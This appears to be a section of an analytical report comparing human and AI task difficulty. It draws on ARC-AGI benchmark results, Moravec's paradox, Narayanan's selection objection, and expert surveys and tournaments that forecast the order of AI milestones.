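ARC-AGI is a series of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Each puzzle in version 1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Version 2 has the same format but requires several steps of reasoning. Version 3 consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and how to win.

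| Version | Released | Typical human time | Human results | Early AI score | Best AI score, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2019 | 30 seconds | 64% on average | about 20% (2020) | 98.5% |
| 2 | March 2025 | 5 minutes | 60% on average | 3% (o3) | 95.8% |
| 3 | March 2026 | 8 minutes | At least 2 of 10 people finished each game | 0.5% | 100% |

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), by the non-profit that runs the tests, reports the human times, the version 3 results and the early scores on versions 1 and 3. The human average and the early AI score for version 2 come from the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, and the latest scores come from ARC Prize's results table. The time for version 3 is the median for successful attempts. The foundation keeps some puzzles private, so people and AI systems did not always attempt the same ones.

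The two versions also used different human panels. For version 1, an independent study recruited 1,729 online workers, who averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. For version 2, the foundation tested more than 400 people without special training and kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. The same post notes that these testers weren't a representative sample.

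For version 3, the foundation paid members of the public $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session at a testing centre in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they finished. The paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. Ten people tried each of 414 candidate games, and a game could qualify only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The final collection has 135 games.

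The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can. A game that only one person in ten could finish would still pass the two-person rule about a quarter of the time.

AI scores on version 3 depend on how many moves the system uses. For each level, the foundation divides a human baseline number of moves by the AI system's number and squares the result. A system that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The human 100% is not calculated this way, so comparing it with a model's 0.5% exaggerates the gap. But the gap was still very large. If only two people in ten finished each game at about the baseline pace and the rest scored zero, people would average about 20%, or 40 times the best model's score at launch.

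### How quickly the ARC-AGI gaps closed

Version 1 remained hard for AI for about five years. The winning score in the public competition rose from about 20% in 2020 to 53.5% in 2024, and OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, made a breakthrough in December 2024. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning competition score on version 2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026. The best general-purpose models passed the human average of 60% within 20 months of version 2's release.

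The gap between people and AI on ARC-AGI-3 closed in about six months. Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. The model used fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

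The difference between those two scores suggests that much of the earlier gap had little to do with the puzzles. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported results for GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings that let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. With both on, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first using the official software. People can remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the official test was in this respect harder for the models than for people. The effect persists in GPT-6.2 Astra, which Faisal reports scores 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% without.

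Training on similar puzzles may also have helped models on versions 1 and 2. The foundation noticed that Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number in the grids, although the prompt had not explained which colour each number stood for. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the training data included ARC puzzles, and suspects that companies trained models on large numbers of similar ones, whether deliberately or not.

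For a tester, how quickly models improve matters more than why. A step in a dangerous task that is trivial for people but that every model fails may look like a lasting barrier. On ARC-AGI-3, such a barrier disappeared in half a year, and a change of settings immediately removed part of it.

### Human difficulty within ARC-AGI

Comparing the versions is a rough check of whether human difficulty still predicts AI difficulty among puzzles of this type. The table shows five of the models that ARC Prize listed in October and November 2026.

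| Model | Version 1 (30 seconds) | Version 2 (5 minutes) | Version 3 (8 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

All 13 models listed between October 7 and November 20 did worse on version 2 than on version 1. In METR's terms, the median drop is a slope of about 0.5 per doubling of human time, close to the 0.6 typical of METR's software tasks. The two slopes are close partly because the foundation designed version 2 to be harder for models after they had improved on version 1.

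Human time is a very poor predictor of how scores change between versions 2 and 3. The version 3 games take people only about 1.6 times as long as the version 2 puzzles. With a slope of 0.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 should have dropped from 61% to about 53%, but it scored 2.8%. The strict scoring explains some of this gap, since slow successes receive almost no credit. The rest probably comes from replacing fixed puzzles with games that the player has to explore. The strongest models, however, score slightly higher on the games than on the version 2 puzzles.

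The software around the model also affected scores on some games but not others. Researchers at Duke University used a few of the public games to build a program that helps models play. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. Both games had passed the same test of being easy for people.

### Recognising images

Seeing the pictures in ARC-AGI doesn't seem to be the main difficulty for models. Claude Opus 4.6 received frames in the same format when it scored 0% and when it scored 97.1%, and the foundation concludes that perception was not the limiting factor. In tests of computer use, however, agents do fail because they misjudge what is on the screen.

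Object recognition is a clearer case of a visual task that is easy for people and used to be hard for AI. People name everyday objects at a glance, but computers did this poorly until about 2012, 24 years after *Mind Children* was published. Performance then rose sharply with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Narayanan notes that researchers had largely worked out the underlying ideas in the 1980s, before the book appeared. The breakthrough also required graphics chips, and the idea of using them for AI only took hold around 2012.

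Narayanan tells this story to show that Moravec's paradox is a poor predictor of when a breakthrough will come. He is right, but the story also supports part of Moravec's explanation, that vision was hard because it needed far more computing power than machines then had.

An AI system can recognise a clock with hands and still misread it, because reading it also requires telling the hands apart, measuring their angles and combining the angles into a time. People, too, learn to name a clock years before they can read one. Human difficulty could therefore correctly predict which of these two tasks AI systems learn first, even if they learned both long after chess. Testing this would require scores for people and models on the same set of images, ranging from easy to hard, rather than dates of breakthroughs.

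### Robots in homes and on roads

Tasks that are easy for people have stayed hard for AI longest in robotics. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec expected the first general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010, and thought they might eventually clean bathrooms and cook meals. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) called the hope of household robots the "one big exception" to a set of forecasts that had otherwise held up well. Companies had sold cleaning and transport robots that followed prepared paths, but customers weren't interested and the firms failed. In 2026, Narayanan was still asking whether robots would fold clothes and load dishwashers at home, and counted football among the tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

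These accounts show that the inversion has lasted for decades, but none gives a success rate, so they don't show how large it is now. Measuring it directly would require people and robots to attempt the same chores in the same unfamiliar kitchens, enough times to separate luck from ability.

In robotics, how hard a task is for people has been a poor predictor of how soon robots could do it. By the time of Moravec's paper, factory robots already did spot welding and spray painting, which people need training to do well, but robots could not reliably pick household objects out of clutter. Unlike a home, a factory can put every part in the same place each time. How well people can control a robot's surroundings may therefore predict its success better than how hard people find the task.

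Driving shows how long such a gap can take to close. Waymo began testing its cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and Narayanan writes that self-driving cars are now much safer than human drivers. That claim is about averages, so the cars could still fail in situations that people find easy.

### Narayanan's selection objection

Narayanan argues that nobody has tested the paradox, and that it seems true because of which tasks people discuss. Many tasks are easy for both humans and computers, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, but programmers solve them without anyone taking notice. Others, such as predicting stock prices or which songs will be hits, are hard for both, and researchers mostly leave these alone because they make no progress. This leaves people discussing the tasks on which humans and AI differ.

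A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose human and AI difficulty agree for 300 of 400 tasks, and all 100 mismatched tasks attract attention but only 30 of the other 300 do.

| Type of task | All tasks | Tasks that attract attention |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 150 | 15 |
| Hard for both | 150 | 15 |
| Easy for people, hard for AI | 50 | 50 |
| Hard for people, easy for AI | 50 | 50 |
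| Correlation | 0.50 | −0.54 |

The correlation between human and AI difficulty is clearly positive, but someone who knew only the tasks that attract attention would conclude that it is negative.

ARC-AGI is open to this objection because, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), every version is designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". AI's low scores at launch therefore show only that a determined designer could still find such tasks, not how common they are. The time AI then took to catch up is informative however the tasks were chosen.

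The objection holds against the broad version of the paradox. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* makes a similar point about selection, using two examples: single-digit arithmetic is easy for both people and AI, and geopolitical forecasting is hard for both. It still treats the paradox as a useful observation, as long as it isn't taken to mean that human and AI difficulty are opposites.

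Moravec's narrower claim is easier to defend. The laboratories that gave their reasoning programs cameras and arms in the 1970s expected block-stacking to work, and Moravec describes the result as a shock. Because the researchers chose the task before they knew computers were bad at it, selection after the fact can't explain the failure.

The narrower claim in Epoch AI's *Moravec's paradox* covers only tasks that the brain performs with highly optimised methods, and one condition is that the task must be old in evolutionary terms. The age of a skill is a predictor that anyone could rate without knowing how well AI performs the skill. Epoch AI also gives an example of a task that is hard for people and easy for AI. Many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer complex questions about them fairly accurately. At 250 words a minute, a person would need more than three hours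 just to read the text.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary account, because abstract reasoning may depend on everything older parts of the brain learned to do rather than being a separate, recent skill. On this view, a task's difficulty for AI depends on whether it is closed, like chess, with fixed rules and immediate feedback, or open, like legal argument. Moravec's own estimates partly support this view, because they put common sense with perception among the things computers did worst. The mathematical proofs of late 2026 fit both accounts, since mathematics is a recent human skill and a program can check the answers. The difficulty of folding clothes also fits both, because it is an old kind of skill and an open task. The accounts give different predictions for other tasks, such as recognising objects in photographs with known labels, where the skill is old but the labels give immediate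 feedback. AI mastered this task well before it could prove new theorems, which favours Narayanan's account in this case.

### What a fair sample would need

*AI Snake Oil questions* (2024), a set of discussion questions on a Princeton website, gives two possible meanings of "hard for AI": the computing power a task requires, or the human effort needed to build a system that does it. "Hard for people" is just as vague. A one-year-old's skills are easy in the sense that nearly everyone has them and uses them within seconds, but some take months to learn. Researchers would have to choose one measure of difficulty for people and one for AI before looking at any results.

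They would then need to draw tasks at random from a list that nobody compiled with AI in mind. The MIT survey of workplace tasks came fairly close by starting from a government catalogue of occupations, but it kept only tasks where a language model could save time, which removed most of the physical work Moravec was writing about. A catalogue of jobs also omits things that everyone can do and nobody is paid for, such as recognising a friend's face. The sample would have to include these, as well as tasks that are easy for both people and AI and tasks that are hard for both.

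The people tested should be a representative group working under the same conditions as the AI systems, including the same limits on what they may remember from one step to the next. About 85 tasks would usually be enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.3 from zero. But researchers would need that many tasks of each kind to find out whether human difficulty predicts AI success within perception or movement as it does within software. They would also have to give the same tasks to several generations of AI systems.

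## Experts' forecasts of the order of AI milestones

In 2016, AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, and academic colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. They chose the tasks before anyone knew when machines would be able to do most of them, so the list largely avoids the selection problem that Narayanan sees behind Moravec's paradox. The survey can therefore help test whether experts can predict the order in which AI will master tasks, even if they get the dates wrong.

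### The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, which received 352 responses (a 21% response rate). AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated nearly all the questions and received 738 responses (17%). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which drew on six conferences and journals and received 2,778 responses (15%). Each respondent judged only a few tasks, so each task received between 24 and 52 answers in 2016 and about 250 in 2023.

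The milestones have precise and sometimes unusual conditions. A robot has to fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee. A Go program has to beat the best players after training on only as many games as they have played. A system has to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, an American mathematics contest for undergraduates. In mathematical research, it has to routinely come up with and prove theorems worthy of top journals.

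| Task | 2016, combined forecast | 2016, median answer | 2022, median answer | 2023, combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 2022 | 2021–22 | 2027 | by 2033 |
| Beat the best Go players with equal training | 2034 | 2024–25 | 2032 | by 2033 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | 2051 | 2027 | by 2033 |
| Write a bestseller | 2049 | 2046 | 2032 | about 2030 |
| Do publishable mathematical research | 2059 | 2066 | 2037 | about 2045 |

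Grace and colleagues produced the combined forecasts by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves and taking the year in which the average reached 50%. The median answers come from *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's 2023 essay comparing the first two surveys with what happened. The two methods can rank tasks differently. For example, Go is fourth from last in the 2016 combined forecasts but near the middle by median answer.

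### Predicted and actual order

The table below lists 13 tasks with fairly clear outcomes, ordered by the combined 2016 forecast. For events up to June 2023, it uses the verdicts that Alexander reports. Tied tasks each get the average of their ranks, and tasks that AI had not done are ranked after all the others.

| Task | Forecast, years ahead | Predicted place | Outcome | Actual place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
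| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 3.0 | 1 | Not done by June 2023 | 12.5 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | 2 | 2019, Pluribus beat professionals | 1 |
| Fold laundry | 5.6 | 3 | Still in doubt in January 2026 | 12.5 |
| Sort much longer lists than in training | 6.2 | 4 | 2022, ChatGPT | 6 |
| Answer simple factual questions | 7.2 | 5 | 2022, ChatGPT | 6 |
| Write simple Python programs | 8.2 | 6 | 2021, judges' verdict | 2.5 |
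| Write a good school history essay | 9.6 | 7 | 2023, judges' verdict | 9 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 9.8 | 8 | 2022, ChatGPT | 6 |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 10.0 | 9 | 2022, ChatGPT | 6 |
| Explain its moves in a game | 10.2 | 10 | 2022, ChatGPT | 6 |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 11.6 | 11 | 2021, judges' verdict | 2.5 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 33.8 | 12 | 2025–26, inferred from olympiads | 10 |
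| Do publishable mathematical research | 43.4 | 13 | 2026, proofs of open problems | 11 |

The rank correlation between the two orders is almost zero. With only 13 tasks, a true correlation of up to about 0.5 in either direction could also produce this result.

Some rows have weaker evidence than others. The Putnam entry is based on AI systems' gold-level olympiad results in 2025 and a perfect score in 2026, which make success on an undergraduate contest very likely. AI may have reached the Angry Birds and laundry milestones since the dates in the table.

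The verdicts are also open to dispute. *Atari early* counts beating professional testers at all Atari games as done by 2020, but Alexander's list marks it as not done in 2023. Alexander dates speech transcription to 2022 in one table and leaves it open in another. The mathematics results are mostly proofs of problems that people had posed, so they don't fully meet the condition that AI must generate its own theorems.

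| Change to the table | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00 |
| Add Atari, done in 2020 | 0.04 |
| Add Atari, not done | −0.03 |
| Add speech transcription, done in 2022 | 0.00 |
| Add speech transcription, not done | −0.08 |
| Count mathematical research as not done | 0.06 |
| Suppose AI mastered Angry Birds in 2024 | 0.13 |
| Leave out Angry Birds and laundry | 0.57 |
| Leave out both mathematics tasks | −0.29 |

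No single disputed verdict matters much. The choice of tasks matters far more, because the experts expected Angry Birds and laundry to come first but got the order of most other tasks roughly right.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls a task feasible if a well-funded laboratory could manage it within a year "if they chose to". This definition makes forecasts harder to check in general, because outcomes show only what laboratories did. Few companies would profit from a champion Angry Birds player or from a Go program trained on very few games, so either might have been feasible for years before anyone demonstrated it.

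### All 32 tasks in June 2023

Comparing only tasks with clear outcomes leaves out most of those still open in 2023, such as writing a hit song. All 32 tasks can be compared by setting a cutoff of June 2023 and treating the 21 still open then as tied for last. Using the median answers and counting speech transcription as done, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order is 0.23 for the 2016 survey and 0.31 for the 2022 survey. Alexander's figure for the 2022 survey is 0.1 to 0.2, "depending on how you calculate it". With 32 tasks, none of these values is clearly different from zero.

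The orders of milestones forecast in the 2022 survey and the earlier one correlate at 0.62, considerably higher than either forecast's correlation with the actual order. A tester who consulted several panels of experts could mistake their agreement for accuracy.

Part of the problem is that most of the forecasts were very close together. At least 18 of the 32 combined forecasts from 2016 lie between 7 and 12 years. Small errors can change the order of tasks within a range this narrow, as they can within any narrow range of difficulty. Only a few tasks, including the two mathematics tasks, had forecasts clearly apart from the rest.

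### Good dates with a poor order

Judged by dates alone, the 2016 survey's forecasts did well at first. Levermore (2023) found that experts had expected AI to reach nine milestones by early 2023 and that it had reached ten. Levermore also calculated the experts' Brier score, the average squared difference between an event's forecast probability and its outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). They scored 0.21, where lower is better and giving every event a 50% chance scores 0.25. Their score would have been worse if they had forecast all the milestones 1.5 times sooner or later.

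However, that score is barely better than the 0.22 that someone would have scored by giving each of the 32 tasks the same 28% chance (nine out of 32). The experts predicted roughly the right number of successes, but they had little ability to predict which tasks would succeed.

The experts surveyed in 2022 gave much less accurate dates than their predecessors. AI reached nine milestones earlier than their median forecasts and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside their 90% confidence intervals. They also gave future dates for things AI had already done, including winning at poker. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey and met five milestones that the experts had expected to take between four and ten years.

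Alexander suggests that experts may choose a number of years that sounds right for an easy, medium or hard problem, regardless of the current date. In both surveys, they put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten, and hard ones about 50. If they always gave the same number of years, every date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, but the median date moved three years. This habit would produce inaccurate dates whenever progress sped up, but it would not by itself change the predicted order of the milestones.

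If experts predict the order of milestones correctly but AI reaches each one in half the expected time, a task chosen to warn of a dangerous capability still comes before it, though testers have half as long to prepare. If the predicted order is wrong, the dangerous capability may come first.

### Changes between surveys

After 2016, forecasts changed most for the tasks that experts had expected AI to achieve last. By 2022, the median forecast had moved 29 years earlier for mathematical research, 24 years for winning the Putnam competition and 14 years for writing a bestseller. Experts now expected AI to win the Putnam in the same year that a robot could fold laundry. On the available evidence, this still placed laundry folding too early relative to the Putnam.

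From 2022 to 2023, the forecasts for 21 of the 32 tasks moved earlier and those for 11 moved later, with an average change of one year. The forecast for a bestseller again moved substantially, to about 2030, according to an AI Impacts blog post. The forecast for publishable mathematics hardly changed. The table shows a delay from 2037 to 2045 because it uses the combined forecast for one year and the median answer for the other.

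The 2023 survey also added seven tasks, including installing the wiring in a new home and solving a long-standing mathematical problem from a list. Experts predicted that AI would be able to do the wiring in 17 years and solve the mathematical problem in 27 years, the longest forecast for any task. GPT-6 Astra completed the mathematical task within three years by solving two of 68 Erdős problems without human help, while household robots remained limited.

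### How the wording changed the answers

Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of being reached, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The two forms should give matching answers, but in 2023 the 50% date for AI that outperforms people at every task was 17 years away with the first form and 34 with the second. In 2016, asking for the year shortened forecasts by about 29% after adjusting for respondents' backgrounds. That would cut a ten-year forecast to about seven years, a difference of more than half the width of the range that contains most tasks.

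Splitting respondents evenly between the two forms keeps this from favouring any one task, provided the form affects all tasks alike. A more serious problem is that some answers put events in a logically impossible order. A machine that does every task better than human workers can also do an AI researcher's job. Yet in 2016 respondents expected machines to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers" in about 45 years, but to do the job of an AI researcher only in 80 to 124 years, depending on where the respondents had studied.

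Grace and colleagues found the same conflict in 2023, when the combined forecast was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. They suggest that, when asked about occupations instead of tasks, respondents may picture physical work or think about employers adopting AI rather than what is feasible. Whatever the cause, combining answers to differently worded questions can put milestones in an order that is wrong regardless of when they are reached.

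Experts who disagreed about the pace of AI progress largely agreed on the order of milestones. In 2016, survey respondents who had studied in Asia expected AI to outperform people at everything in 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take 74. Both groups, and Europeans, expected machines to replace truck drivers and shop assistants before surgeons, and AI researchers last. Their orders differed only in that the Asian group put shop assistants about two months ahead of truck drivers.

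### Tournaments and expert panels

Forecasting tournaments have clearer rules for deciding who was right. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they gave to results that AI later achieved.

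| AI outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (contest problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level olympiad performance by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts thought these outcomes were two to four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but both groups were most surprised by the olympiad result and least surprised by the QuALITY result. They disagreed much more about the pace of progress than about the relative difficulty of the tasks. The tournament can't show whether the order of difficulty they agreed on was right, because each question had its own threshold.

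The same forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so their underestimates of AI progress did not simply reflect a general pessimism about technology. Over all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* cites a 2021 analysis of 64 earlier AI questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had instead overestimated progress.

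In August and September 2025, the institute's later panel asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters to estimate the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median expert estimate of 60% by 2040. If the yearly chance were constant, that estimate would imply only about a 7% chance by November 2026, when Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis.

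One early success is consistent with a well-calibrated 7% forecast. The median also doesn't show how much the experts differed. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

### Cotra's revised forecast

Cotra's January 2026 forecast of METR's time horizon covered only how far AI would get by the end of the year, because human completion time already fixes the order of tasks on that scale. Cotra's median was 24 hours, while the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra gave a 20% chance to a time horizon of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance to one of more than about 40.

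By March 5, after METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra considered the January median much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead. No measurement had yet passed that median, but the rate of growth had changed, since one new model had more than doubled the horizon with ten months of the year left.

Recent models reached a time horizon of one working week in November. If that means about 40 hours, it is at the top of Cotra's original range and well below the revised guess. At the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would take almost five more months to reach 100 hours. The comparison is rough because Cotra was forecasting results on tasks like those in the older collection.

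Cotra also doubts that human completion time will keep ranking tasks correctly by difficulty as they get longer. A team can divide a month-long project into parts, which isn't practical for an hour of debugging. If a year of software work is a bundle of shorter tasks, AI agents that can manage 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size by dividing them up. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. A colleague at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need.

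### Whether experts ranked tasks by human difficulty

The surveys included no question about how hard the tasks are for people, but the wording of the tasks gives a rough indication. Fifteen of the tasks in the 2016 survey require performance at the level of experts, professionals or champions, or work good enough for a top journal or a bestseller list. Eight require more ordinary performance, such as that of a novice, a school pupil or a shop employee.

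| Human standard in the question | Tasks | Median forecast | Done by June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top performers | 15 | 10.8 years | 3 |
| Ordinary people | 8 | 8.1 years | 2 |

Experts tended to expect the more demanding tasks later, but by 2023 AI had done about the same share of the tasks in each group. The groups are small, and a high standard in an easy activity may be less demanding than a modest standard in a hard one. Still, human difficulty seems to have influenced the forecasts more than the outcomes.

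Experts may have judged AI by human standards, which would explain some of their worst forecasts, including those for mathematics and laundry. They expected AI to take more than 30 years to do research mathematics or write a bestseller, which few people can do, but expected a robot to fold a shirt, which almost anyone can do, within six years.

Some forecasts clearly weren't based on human difficulty. Experts expected AI to beat the world's best poker players within four years, before it could write a school essay, presumably because they knew of recent progress in games. They forecast a late date for Go because of the limit on training games, which is unrelated to how hard the game is for people. Human difficulty also doesn't explain why they expected AI to beat the best Angry Birds players before it reached any other milestone.

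Experts did better when they compared tasks of the same kind. They expected AI to succeed in the Putnam competition before it did research mathematics, and it did. They also expected AI to write school essays long before bestsellers. Among the three question-answering tasks, they put simple facts first, open-ended questions next and questions with no settled answer last. That order may well have been right, but ChatGPT met all three milestones at once, so the easiest would have given testers no advance warning of the hardest.
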